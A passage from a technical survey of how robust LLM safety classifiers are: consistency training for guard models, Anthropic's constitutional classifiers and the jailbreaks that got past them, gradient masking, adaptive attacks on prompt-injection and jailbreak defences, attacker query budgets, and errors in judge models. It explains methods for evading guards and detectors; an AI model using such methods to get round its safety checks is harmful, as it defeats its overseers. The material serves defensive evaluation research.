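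The original guard scored 100% on the unaltered texts, so the adapters lowered the score by 8 points. The 100% is flattering because the team accepted a label when Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's moderation service and a human agreed on it. AdvBench contains only harmful requests, so the adapted guard missed 8 in 100 unaltered requests that the original had caught. On a benchmark of 100 texts, half of them harmless, the same loss could mean a false positive rate of 16% if all 8 errors fell on the harmless texts.

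In a further test on BeaverTails, accuracy averaged 66% over five attacks with only the adapter after the embeddings. Adding an attention correction at every fifth layer raised the average to 97% but lowered accuracy on unaltered texts by 2 points. In the main results, accuracy was lowest against two sentence-rewriting attacks, at 73% and 66% on AdvBench. These attacks reword a whole sentence, so they leave less out-of-place text for the adapter to cancel.

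### Training for the same verdict on every paraphrase

A guard's verdict can also change without an attack. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) gives the example of two polite refusals that a chatbot might write. One guard gave the first a safety score of 0.98 and the second 0.41, which counts as unsafe.

Their training method needs no human labels. A language model writes several paraphrases of an answer, and the same model then removes those whose meaning has changed. The guard scores each remaining version, which gives p₁, …, pₙ, and the method computes a single target p̂ for the whole group. Training then minimizes the average distance from it,

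loss = (1/n) Σ |pᵢ − p̂|.

Training the guards towards the mean score, the obvious target, made them worse. Most answers in the data were safe, and this training raised scores in general. The guards changed their verdicts less often, partly because they classified nearly everything as safe, and their accuracy on BeaverTails fell.

Pinneri and Louizos instead choose the target according to how the scores are spread. They use the 25th percentile if a few scores are much higher than the rest, the 75th if a few are much lower, and the 40th if the spread is even. Suppose a guard gives five paraphrases the scores 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.80 and 0.95. Using the mean, 0.56, as the target would train the guard to label all five safe, whereas using the 25th percentile, 0.35, trains it to label all five unsafe.

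The rule is less cautious in the other direction. With scores of 0.05, 0.20, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70, the target is 0.65, and the guard learns to ignore the two wordings whose low scores indicated possible harm. In either case the target comes from the guard's own scores, so if the guard misjudges most versions of an answer, training spreads the mistake to the rest.

The team tested six guards. The flip rate is the share of answers for which at least one paraphrase changes the verdict.

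| Guard | Flip rate before | Flip rate after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 44.5% | 24.7% | 72.5% | 74.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 50.9% | 18.2% | 68.7% | 72.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 27.9% | 9.1% | 80.8% | 82.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 28.4% | 15.2% | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.8% | 15.7% | 47.7% | 49.1% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 35.0% | 6.5% | 48.0% | 49.1% |

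Accuracy rose by an average of 1.6 percentage points, whereas with the mean, verdicts had become more consistent but less accurate. Even so, a consistent guard can still be inaccurate. After training, the smaller version of ShieldGemma gave the most consistent verdicts of all six guards, yet it was right less than half the time.

The flip rates exaggerate how often an ordinary answer is affected. Each is an unweighted average of the rates for answers the guard scored as clearly unsafe, ambiguous and clearly safe. For Llama Guard 3 8B before training, those three rates were 50%, 83% and 0.25%. Clearly safe answers probably make up most of the data, but they count for only a third of the average.

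The team tested the guards on answers rewritten in styles absent from training, such as legal jargon and pirate talk. After training, the flip rate among clearly unsafe answers fell from 58% to 37% for Llama Guard 3 8B and from 20% to 17% for Granite Guardian 8B. Among clearly safe answers, it rose from 6.5% to 10.0% for Llama Guard and from 18.9% to 26.9% for Granite Guardian. Some of the rise may come from regrouping, because each guard's own scores determine which answers count as clearly safe, but the training seems to have made false alarms on odd but harmless wording more common. None of these paraphrases was an attack, and the team did not search for wordings that the trained guards would miss.

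### Anthropic's constitution-based training data

Anthropic's classifiers also learn from altered examples, on a much larger scale. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic starts from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the list permits explaining high-school chemistry but forbids purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers for every category. Anthropic then translates and paraphrases them, rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks and combines these alterations. Another model generates further attacks from descriptions of known techniques.

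This method trains on known attacks and uses a generator to produce a very large collection of them. The alterations come from a list and don't depend on the current classifier's mistakes, so there is no inner maximization step. The harmless half of the constitution limits false alarms by giving the classifier many innocent requests about the same subjects. Detection improved with larger classifiers, more training data and, in general, more kinds of alteration.

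The team tested two systems. The first was a prototype, which about 183 active participants attacked for an estimated 4,720 hours, trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They knew how the system was built, could query it freely and received feedback on their first report, so their attacks were adaptive. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which is too much for any public service.

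The second system used smaller classifiers and a larger set of harmless examples. The team tested it on 5,681 jailbreak attempts built from techniques and alterations absent from the training data. Anthropic reported that the classifiers reduced the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and increased computation by 23.7%. Some of the attacks were designed to get past classifiers in general, but the set was fixed and none was adapted to this system. The 4.4% figure may also be slightly too low, because the team had tuned the thresholds on its jailbreak dataset.

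An adaptive test followed in February 2025, when Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 339 participants who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours in total attacking the system. Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works across most or all of the harmful questions. The attack was easier than it would be in practice, because an automatic grader told participants when they had succeeded and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. Even so, the low success rate of thousands of prepared attacks had not ruled out a single strategy that defeated the system on every question.

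### The successor system

Cunningham and colleagues kept the synthetic data but changed what the classifiers read and how they work together. Further testing had shown that the first generation was vulnerable to attackers who scattered a request through harmless material, or had the model write its answer in a code that looked innocent without the question. Such attacks made the model's answers worse. On a test of graduate-level science, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under another. The gap between the two suggests that a better attack could preserve more of the model's accuracy.

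The new system's first stage is a linear probe, whose training had to solve a problem with labels. Each training conversation has one label for the whole, but the probe must judge every token as it appears. Ordinary training would penalize the probe for treating the innocent opening of a harmful conversation as harmless. The team therefore weights the loss at position t by

exp(zₜ) / Σ exp(zⱼ),

where zₜ is the probe's smoothed raw score there and the sum runs over all positions. If the scores at three positions are −4, −4 and 3, the third receives 99.8% of the weight, and the probe can call the first two harmless at almost no cost. In a harmless conversation, the same weighting concentrates the penalty on the highest score, which discourages isolated false alarms.

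On about 7,000 recorded attacks, the probe let through roughly 1.4%. The attacks came from people whose other attempts the team had kept out of the training data, but they had been aiming at other systems. The better evidence is from human attackers who worked on each complete system:

| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Queries by attackers | Production traffic refused | Computing cost (first generation = 100) |
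|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Single exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two text classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then probe with text classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final system uses about a fortieth as much computation as the single exchange classifier, because the probe passes only about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds roughly 1% to the computation needed to run the guarded model.

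The final system's refusal rate is 0.05%, about a third lower than the first-generation system's 0.073% in the newer comparison, but slightly higher than the rates of the two intermediate systems. Anthropic reports a larger drop of 87%, which it measures from the 0.38% rate in the 2025 paper.

The evidence for greater robustness is also weak. At the first generation's rate, 198,000 queries would produce about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. The comparison isn't exact either, because the team changed the questions and rewards between rounds. Testers found no universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours. Paid testers of the two-stage text system hadn't found one either, but experts outside the programme later broke it with automated tools and a great deal of effort.

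### Retraining after a bypass

A developer can also add attacks to the training data as people discover them. In 2026, a report from Amazon described a way around the cybersecurity classifier on Claude Fable 5. Anthropic trained a new classifier on that technique and found that it blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Because the test used the same technique as the training, the result doesn't predict how well the classifier would block the next one.

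Some of the protection in deployed systems comes from where the developer sets the threshold for blocking. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of mostly harmless requests that its cybersecurity classifiers block on purpose, so that a request has to look clearly safe to get through. The company made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A wider margin catches more disguised requests, including some unlike any training example, but it also blocks more legitimate users' requests.

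Anthropic launched Fable 5 with biology classifiers that it knew would block many legitimate questions and pass them to a less capable model. It accepted this because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic had cut those blocks by about 85% by August 2026, while still blocking work such as virology and toxicology that could be used for good or harm.

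Automated attackers could bring this cycle of discovery and repair closer to adversarial training. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that finds at least as many serious jailbreaks of its chemical and biological weapons classifiers as all its bug bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as completed on October 6, after a comparison with bounties run on the biological weapons classifiers from April to September. If developers add the attacks this method finds to the training data and then repeat the search on the retrained classifier, the loop approximates the min-max objective, because each round uses the latest classifier's mistakes.

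## Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

An attack on a classifier can fail because no change within the budget fools the classifier, or because such a change exists and the search missed it. The test result is the same in both cases, so a defence can score well on the test by making the search harder without fixing any of the classifier's errors.

### How a defence can hide its errors

Suppose a guard model scores inputs between 0 and 1 and flags those that score at least 0.5. Its developer then rounds the score, so that the guard outputs only 0 or 1. The verdicts don't change, so every input that fooled the old guard also fools the new one. But an attack that follows the gradient now fails, because the rounded score almost never changes when the input changes slightly. A developer who tested the guard only with this attack would wrongly conclude that rounding had made it robust.

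Researchers call this effect gradient masking. Harmful changes to the input still exist, but the gradient no longer shows their direction. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three causes. Rounding and similar operations leave the gradient missing or wrong. Randomness changes it from run to run, so a single estimate is unreliable. Very long computations can make it vanish or explode. Extreme confidence also shrinks the gradient. When a classifier converts a raw score z to σ(z), where σ is the sigmoid function, the slope at z = 20 is about two billionths.

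Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences for image classifiers accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. All nine were presented as resistant to attackers with full access to the model, but none had certified robustness. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the team broke six of these completely and one partly within the original papers' perturbation budgets. The other two used adversarial training, and the team couldn't reduce their accuracy below what their developers had claimed.

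One of the broken defences, thermometer encoding, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. Combined with adversarial training, it reportedly kept 80% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues cut that to 30%. A network with adversarial training alone kept 47%, so adding the encoding had lowered accuracy under attack. Because the encoding weakened the attack used in training as well as the one used in testing, the network had learned from examples that were too easy. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues later found the same loss in many defences that their developers had combined with adversarial training (*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, 2020).

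### Five warning signs and a defence that showed none

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of gradient masking. Each is a result that should not occur if the attack is working properly:

- An attack that takes a single step beats one that takes many.
- Attackers without access to the gradient do better than attackers with it.
- Some inputs survive even when the attacker may change them without limit. An unlimited attacker could swap the picture for a different one, so success should reach 100%.
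- Random sampling finds errors where the gradient-based attack finds none.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

The original results for thermometer encoding showed one of these signs. Attacks built on a different network, without access to the defended network's gradient, cut the defended network's accuracy to 67%, while the attack with full access left it at 80%.

Developers began to treat the list of five signs as a test that a defence could pass, although Athalye and colleagues had warned that it might not cover every case. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) reported a counterexample called Parametric Noise Injection. This defence adds random noise inside a network and learns how strong the noise should be, and it showed none of the five signs. The team trained networks with and without it on 100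 ImageNet categories, then measured their accuracy under attack. Each attack had a budget that limited how far it could move each colour value on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Budget | No noise | Noise, ordinary attack | Noise, attack with averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 65.4% | 70.3% | 62.7% |
| 4 steps | 50.9% | 60.6% | 44.5% |

Under the ordinary attack, the noise appeared to add about 5 and 10 percentage points. When the attack averaged the gradient over 25 draws of the noise, the networks with noise did about 3 and 6 points worse than those without it. The absence of the five signs is therefore weak evidence of robustness, though their presence is still good evidence that a test is flawed.

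### Averaging out the noise

Averaging works for a simple statistical reason. Let m(x) be the average score of an input x over the defence's noise. Each single score differs from m(x) by a random error with mean zero and standard deviation s. The variances of independent errors add up, so the sum of n scores has variance ns² and their average has variance s²/n. The spread of the average is therefore

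s/√n.

With s = 0.2, a hundred tries reduce the spread to 0.02.

This formula doesn't depend on the number of possible noise values. One of the nine defences from 2018 resized each picture at random and placed it at a random position in a larger frame. Its developers reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed an attack over many more of the random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged over samples of the choices and reduced accuracy to zero, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong ten times out of ten.

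Noise does make attacks more expensive. Suppose an attacker wants to know which of two inputs has the lower average score, and the averages differ by Δ. If the attacker submits each input n times, the measured difference has a spread of s√(2/n). Making Δ twice as large as this spread takes

n = 8s²/Δ²

tries per input. For s = 0.2 and Δ = 0.05, that is 128 tries, and doubling the noise raises it to 512. Attackers can often manage with far fewer, because mistakes at single steps tend to cancel over a long search. Athalye and colleagues needed only ten draws per step against a defence that switched off parts of the network at random. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) reports a similar mixture: adaptive attacks defeated all three randomized defences it tested, but more randomness made the attacks harder.

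An attacker who averages out the noise faces m(x), whose boundary lies where m(x) = τ. If the system adds noise to the score, m(x) is the original score and the boundary doesn't move. If the system adds noise to the input or the weights, m(x) is a smoothed version of the score, and its boundary may lie further from ordinary inputs or nearer to them. Any lasting gain comes from this smoothing, not from the attacker's uncertainty about the next draw, which is why the certificates from randomized smoothing don't require the noise to be secret. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) tested this by converting randomized defences into deterministic versions and found no loss of robustness.

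Unpredictability can even help an attacker, who can resubmit an input until it passes. An attacker who sees only the classifier's decisions can also estimate how close an input came to passing by resubmitting it and counting how often it is flagged. If the noise is normally distributed, a rate of 84% means the input's average score is about one standard deviation above the threshold, and a rate of 69% means it is about half a standard deviation above.

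A developer can make repeated queries useless by making the disturbance depend only on the input, so that the same input always gets the same answer. *ADS-C* (2026) uses this approach to stop people from copying a classifier through its outputs. It probably helps a safety classifier less, because an attacker can get a new disturbance by adding a space or changing one pixel. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) rejects a randomized version of its own method because an attacker could repeat a query until both possible outputs had appeared. It gives five as the number of queries needed when the outputs are equally likely, but the expected number is three, because the first query reveals one output and the other takes two more queries on average.

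Some noisy defences survive this kind of test. Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, combined noise, training on noisy speech and a vote over transcriptions. They attacked their own system with gradients averaged over 16 passes. The attacks needed perturbations ten times as large as before to make it transcribe even part of a chosen false sentence, and no attack with inaudible noise succeeded. This result is more convincing than one from an ordinary attack, although the system's designers ran the attacks themselves.

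### What adaptive attacks have found

Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how the defence works. Only the threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows and may do, limits the attack. A collection of old jailbreaks doesn't qualify, and neither does an unmodified standard attack program, even if it sends thousands of queries to the defended system.

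Adaptive testing became common in image research within a few years. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts that in 2017 Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten detection methods they examined. At that time, developers had run adaptive tests on hardly any of their own defences. According to Tramèr and colleagues, they had done so for about a third of defences in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

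Tramèr and colleagues still broke all 13 of the recent defences they selected, including the noise test from *The Odds are Odd*. Most of the 13 were no more robust than an undefended network. Their developers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without working out how to adapt it to the new one. No single attack broke all 13, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive testing cannot be automated. A paper's claim to have used adaptive attacks is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless the paper also describes how hard its authors tried to break the defence.

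*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to language models by attacking 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in a file, email or web page so that another person's AI system will follow it. Most of the defences were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero.

| Defence | Type | Success of adaptive attack |
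|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Added instructions | over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Added instructions | over 95% |
| RPO | Added instructions | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training on attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Training on attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI | Detector | over 90% |
| PromptGuard | Detector | over 90% |
| Model Armor | Detector | over 90% |
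| PIGuard | Detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Hidden test task | over 80% |
| MELON | Hidden test task | 95% |

Ten of the 12 rates exceed 90%. The Data Sentinel figure differs slightly from the others because it measures how accurately the model performed the attacker's task instead of the user's. MELON's rate was 76% when the attack didn't use knowledge of the defence. The rates can't be used to rank the defences, because the team used different benchmarks for different defences and chose the attack it expected to work best against each.

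Attacks succeeded far more often in adaptive tests than in static ones. On the static attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, three defenses seemed close to perfect, with attack success rates as low as 1% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching and 2% for MetaSecAlign.

Of the defences, the four detectors are the most similar to guard models, though they look for injected instructions rather than harmful content. Three are small classifiers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks, and the fourth, Model Armor, is a commercial Google product. Many of the successful injections read like ordinary office text, so a detector could flag them only by raising many more false alarms. The four detectors already raised more false alarms than the other defences. The attack also received each detector's confidence score, which many services would hide, so it could succeed less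 often against a service that reveals only its decisions.

Training on a fixed collection of attacks failed in all three cases. Nasr and colleagues write that only adversarial training that optimizes perturbations inside the training loop has given meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack used in that loop. They are comparing ways of training on attacks, so their claim doesn't conflict with certificates. The evidence comes mainly from work on images, including the two defences that withstood Athalye and colleagues' tests. Optimization during training isn't always enough, since Data Sentinel failed even though its developers had trained it with a min-max objective to catch adaptive injections.

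*Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (2026) shows that attacks can exploit a gap in a guard model's training data. Of 34 successful attacks on one version of the guard, 29 relied on an arrangement of the text that appeared in only 162 of 10,000 attacked training examples. Random testing would rarely have tried that arrangement, but a search with access to the guard's scores found it.

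### Two detectors tested in 2026

Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, built a detector that learns only from safe examples. It groups a language model's activations into clusters and flags an input whose activations lie too far from the centre of the nearest cluster. The detector could in principle catch attacks that nobody has seen before. On Llama-3-8B, one version had an AUROC of 0.937 and caught 46% of unsafe examples at a false positive rate of 5%. The unsafe examples came from three existing benchmarks, so these figures don't measure its performance against an attacker who knows how it works. Chen and colleagues don't recommend such detectors as stand-alone replacements for classifiers trained on unsafe examples.

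A high AUROC would not protect against such an attacker, who only needs to score below one fixed threshold. If every harmful input scored just under a threshold that flags 5% of harmless ones, the AUROC would still be about 0.95, although the detector would catch none of the harmful inputs. This detector also uses the same threshold for all clusters, which gives the attacker more room. On Llama-3-8B, the threshold was higher than every safe score in 71 of the 98 clusters that contained at least ten safe examples. An input in one of those 71 clusters could be further from the centre than any safe example there and still pass.

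Attacks on JBShield, another detector that reads activations, reportedly succeeded 0% of the time, even when its developers modified them to target it. JBShield computes one score for harmful content and another for signs of a jailbreak, and flags a prompt only if both are high. Requiring both reduces false alarms, but it also means an attacker has to lower only one score. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, attacked it on Llama-3-8B and succeeded 46.2% of the time on average over five configurations, and 53.4% in the most successful one.

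In their preliminary experiments, an attack that weakened the model's refusals but ignored the detector succeeded in 6 of 98 cases, while the best adaptive attack succeeded in 47 of 88. These totals exclude prompts for which the search produced no candidate. Over all 100 prompts, the best attack and a simpler one that targeted only the detector each succeeded on 47, so the best attack's apparent lead over the simpler one comes from its smaller denominator. Both broke a defence with a reported attack success rate of zero.

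Derya and Sunar then built a replacement that takes 15 measurements across several layers and token positions and flags unusual combinations. It separated their attack from ordinary prompts with an AUROC of 0.99. Because that attack had targeted JBShield, they designed new ones with full knowledge of the replacement. The best succeeded 7% of the time and needed 13 times as much computation. The fall from about half to 7% is encouraging, but the evidence comes from one model and from attacks that only add text after the prompt. Derya and Sunar were also testing their own defence, as JBShield's developers were when they reported 0%.

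### How much power a realistic attacker has

Nasr and colleagues place no artificial limit on the attacker's computation, because they want to know whether a defence works rather than how long it takes to break. They argue that a defence isn't secure if it can be broken by a day of computation on a cluster of graphics processors. Athalye and colleagues had made the same point about images, arguing that a defence doesn't become more robust because an attack takes ten seconds instead of one.

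This reasoning is hard to fault for an open-weight guard. The attacker can download it, search for as long as necessary and submit only the finished attack, so limits on the live service don't affect the search. When the classifier is private and no close copy exists, the attacker has to search by querying the service, and the operator controls how many queries each account gets. At its usual settings, an optimization attack such as GCG evaluates 512 candidates at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total.

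Suppose an operator closes an account after five flags, and the classifier flags 90% of an attacker's attempts. Each account then lasts about 5.6 attempts. A search that needs 256 attempts uses about 46 accounts, and one that needs 256,000 uses about 46,000. A defence that makes the search a thousand times longer helps a great deal here, even though an attacker with unlimited queries would still break it.

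Bans also affect innocent users. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, someone who sends 2,000 harmless requests would get one flag on average. If false positives were independent, about one such user in 270 would reach five flags and lose their account. But false positives tend to affect the same people, such as toxicologists, who would lose their accounts much more often.

Operators can also look for patterns across queries. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports that a monitor of whole interactions protected much better against adaptive and coordinated attacks than filters that check each query alone. The monitor reduced throughput from 35–39 queries a second to about 22. Such monitoring has to cover all users' traffic, because an attacker can spread queries over many accounts. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*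 (2026) concludes that grouping similar queries still won't stop a determined attacker.

Skilled people may need far fewer queries than a program. Nasr and colleagues ran a public contest with more than 500 participants, who had only limited information and feedback. The participants broke every defence. On a selected subset, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases and the participants together in 100%. A defence counts as broken if a single participant gets through, so the contest shows that human attacks exist for all these defences, but not how likely a given person is to find one.

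The same paper accepts that detectors have practical value, because they are easy to install and block some unsophisticated attacks. Whether that is enough depends on the harm. A detector that stops casual misuse may be adequate for a forum that hides insults, since most abuse there comes from people who won't work hard to evade a filter, and one missed insult does little damage. It may be badly inadequate for requests about biological weapons, where a single success could matter and a skilled attacker could pass a working prompt to people who would never have found it themselves.

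Researchers can also measure the effort an attack takes directly, without assuming either a casual user or an attacker with unlimited resources. Cunningham and colleagues' human testers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 queries to Anthropic's newest system, which was not among the 12 defences. That figure gives an operator a starting point for estimating how much effort an attack would take under a given account limit, though it doesn't prove that the system is secure.

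### What a fair test reports

A fair test sets the threat model and the number of attempts in advance. The threat model specifies whether the attacker has the weights, sees scores or sees only decisions, and which changes to the input are allowed. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies of evaluation and safety, calls for fixed attempt budgets. Without a fixed budget, a tester can stop at whatever number makes the defence look best. Reporting attack success at several budgets, such as 1, 30 and 300 attempts, lets operators with different query limits find the figure that applies to them.

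When a test uses several attacks, the result should be the share of inputs that at least one attack breaks. Suppose three attacks each break 20 of 50 inputs. The defence fails on 40% of inputs if all three break the same ones, but it could fail on all 50 if they break mostly different ones. The best single attack has a 40% success rate either way. *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* reports the share broken by at least one attack. It ran three attacks on 50 flagged items, allowed one of them up to 300 calls to the guard per item, and disclosed that it ran the most resource-intensive attack on only 20 items. Even if no attack succeeded on 50 items, some doubt would remain, since a true success rate of 6% would produce no successes about 5% of the time.

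Robustness evaluations should also report the false positive rate at the same threshold and the system's performance on ordinary tasks. An undefended baseline shows how much of the resistance comes from the underlying model. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) includes these measures and the computing power the defence uses in a written protocol. The protocol defines in advance what a strong or weak result would mean, which makes an unwelcome result harder to explain away.

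An evaluation of a randomized defence should also report how many draws of the noise the attack averaged over and how well the same attack works with the noise fixed. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends fixing one draw first. If the attack fails even then, it is probably faulty, and its failure against the full defence is not evidence of robustness. Once it works, the tester can bring the randomness back gradually and see how the success rate changes. Comparing the classifier with a noise-free version, as Popovic and colleagues did, then shows whether the noise adds any robustness.

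No test can try every attack, so how much a failed attack reveals about a defence depends on the effort behind it. A report should describe the failed attempts as well as the best one, and say which parts of the system nobody attacked. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) does this for a stack of jailbreak defences. For all but one defence, the figures come from an attacker who knew the defence. The researchers couldn't attack the remaining one adaptively within their budget, and they label it as not adaptively attacked.

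## Errors in the classifiers that score robustness tests

Most published attack success rates depend on a judge, which is itself a safety classifier. An attack or defence that changes a model's output also changes the judge's input, so it can change the reported success rate without changing how often the model's output is harmful.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for the effect. If a is the true share of attempts that succeed, and TPR and FPR describe the judge's performance on these outputs, the judge will on average report

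measured rate = TPR·a + FPR·(1 − a).

In their example, half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems, and the judge labels 80% of each system's outputs correctly. Yet the measured success rate is 46% for one system and 60% for the other. The formula gives these results if the judge catches 76% of the first system's harmful outputs and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, but catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% for the second. Misses lower the measured rate and false alarms raise it, so two rates may not be comparable even when the judge is equally accurate on both systems.

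### Three changes that mislead judges

Developers usually check a judge against human labels, but the outputs in a robustness test can differ from those in the check. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) names three differences: attacks cause unusual outputs, models have different answering styles, and some subjects are harder to judge than others.

A prompt full of odd characters can make a model produce rambling or made-up text, and the classifiers that judge its answers sometimes label that text harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a judge that flagged answers containing only a marker for an unknown word or the end of a text.

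*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of style by having a language model rewrite 100 answers, half of them harmful, without changing their meaning. Human labels for the new versions matched the original labels at least 99% of the time. When the answers were rewritten to read like stories, the HarmBench judge missed 36% of the harmful ones, up from 12%, and WildGuard missed 12%, up from 2%. Llama Guard 3 missed slightly fewer than before. There were only 50 harmful answers, so a single answer changes these rates by 2 percentage points, but the HarmBench judge missed 12 more answers after the rewrite. Role-play jailbreaks often produce stories, so this error could make them look less successful than they are.

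Judges' accuracy depends on the subject matter. Subtle propaganda, for example, is harder to recognize than explicit violence. Some harmless test prompts are also mislabelled as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one published set of harmful prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. If a model answers that request, a judge that looks for compliance will count a successful attack even though nothing harmful happened.

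### Near-chance accuracy on flagged outputs

Schwinn and colleagues measured how well judges perform under these changes. They ran five kinds of attack, including plain requests, on four open-weight models, using 100 harmful requests. The StrongREJECT judge flagged outputs as harmful, and people then rated 6,642 of the flagged outputs from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). A rating of 3 or more counted as harmful.

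The team tested four other judges (Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench judge) on 2,746 of these outputs. Half were harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The paper gives the judges' average accuracy as 57% in its text and 53% in a caption. On answers to plain requests, the HarmBench judge was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Changing the threshold would not have helped much. On Llama's outputs, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack.

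The judges sometimes made the same errors. For several of the harmful requests, they were nearly unanimous but disagreed with the human labels. The team also measured each judge's accuracy on the outputs that the other three got wrong. If the judges' errors were independent, this would be about the same as the judge's overall accuracy. For three of the four judges, it fell from 51–59% overall to 17–30%. A vote among judges can't correct the errors they share, so it helps less than it would if their errors were independent.

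These results depend heavily on how the team chose the outputs. StrongREJECT had flagged every one, so the harmless half of the test consists entirely of answers it had wrongly flagged. The plain refusals that make up most of a typical test are missing. If a judge correctly classifies all 900 refusals in a test of 1,000 outputs, and 55% of the other 100, its overall accuracy is 95.5%. The study therefore provides little evidence about how guard models perform on ordinary traffic, but it is highly relevant to attack success rates, which count flagged outputs.

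The labelling rule probably also lowered the judges' accuracy. Human labellers counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the instructions it gave would fail in practice. A judge that tests for usable information would sometimes contradict those labels even when it applied its own criterion correctly.

The paper also appears to swap two percentages. It counts 1,437 harmful outputs and 5,205 harmless ones, which makes the harmful share 22%, but it gives the shares as 78% harmful and 22% harmless. It reports that the number of outputs fell with each rating from 1 to 5, so the top three ratings could cover at most 60% of the outputs, and the harmful share can't be 78%. StrongREJECT was therefore wrong about nearly four in five of the outputs in this sample.

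StrongREJECT did much better in Mu's *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), which compared six judges on two sets of human-labelled answers. StrongREJECT was 89.5% accurate on one set and 93.0% accurate on the other. The second set contained 330 answers that weren't refusals, and only 73 of them were successful jailbreaks, so a judge that flagged nothing would have been 78% accurate. But Mu's accuracy and F1 figures imply that about 81% of the answers StrongREJECT flagged in that set were harmful, compared with 22% in Schwinn and colleagues' sample.

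The two studies used different versions of StrongREJECT, but the share of outputs that are harmful may matter as much. If a judge flags 90% of harmful outputs and 2% of harmless ones, 98% of the outputs it flags are harmful when half of all outputs are, but only 18% when one in 200 is. Schwinn and colleagues' tests included an attack with up to 10,000 tries per request, and most tries fail. A judge can therefore be accurate on a balanced test set and still be wrong about most of the outputs it flags in a long attack.

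*Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (Lin, Shen et al., 2025) collected human labels for 11,100 responses, whether or not they had been flagged. Agreement with the human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.76 for GPT-4o, 0.35 for the larger ShieldGemma and about zero for Llama Guard 3. GPT-4o's score may be too high, because people reviewed a response a second time only if the first human score differed enough from GPT-4o's or another model's. If a person and both models made the same mistake, nobody rechecked the label.

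Llama Guard 3 had classified 92% of Eiras and colleagues' original answers correctly, so its accuracy on one set of outputs is a poor guide to its accuracy on another. Pratap and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 as their judge, which makes their reported success rates more uncertain.

### What one flagged output proves

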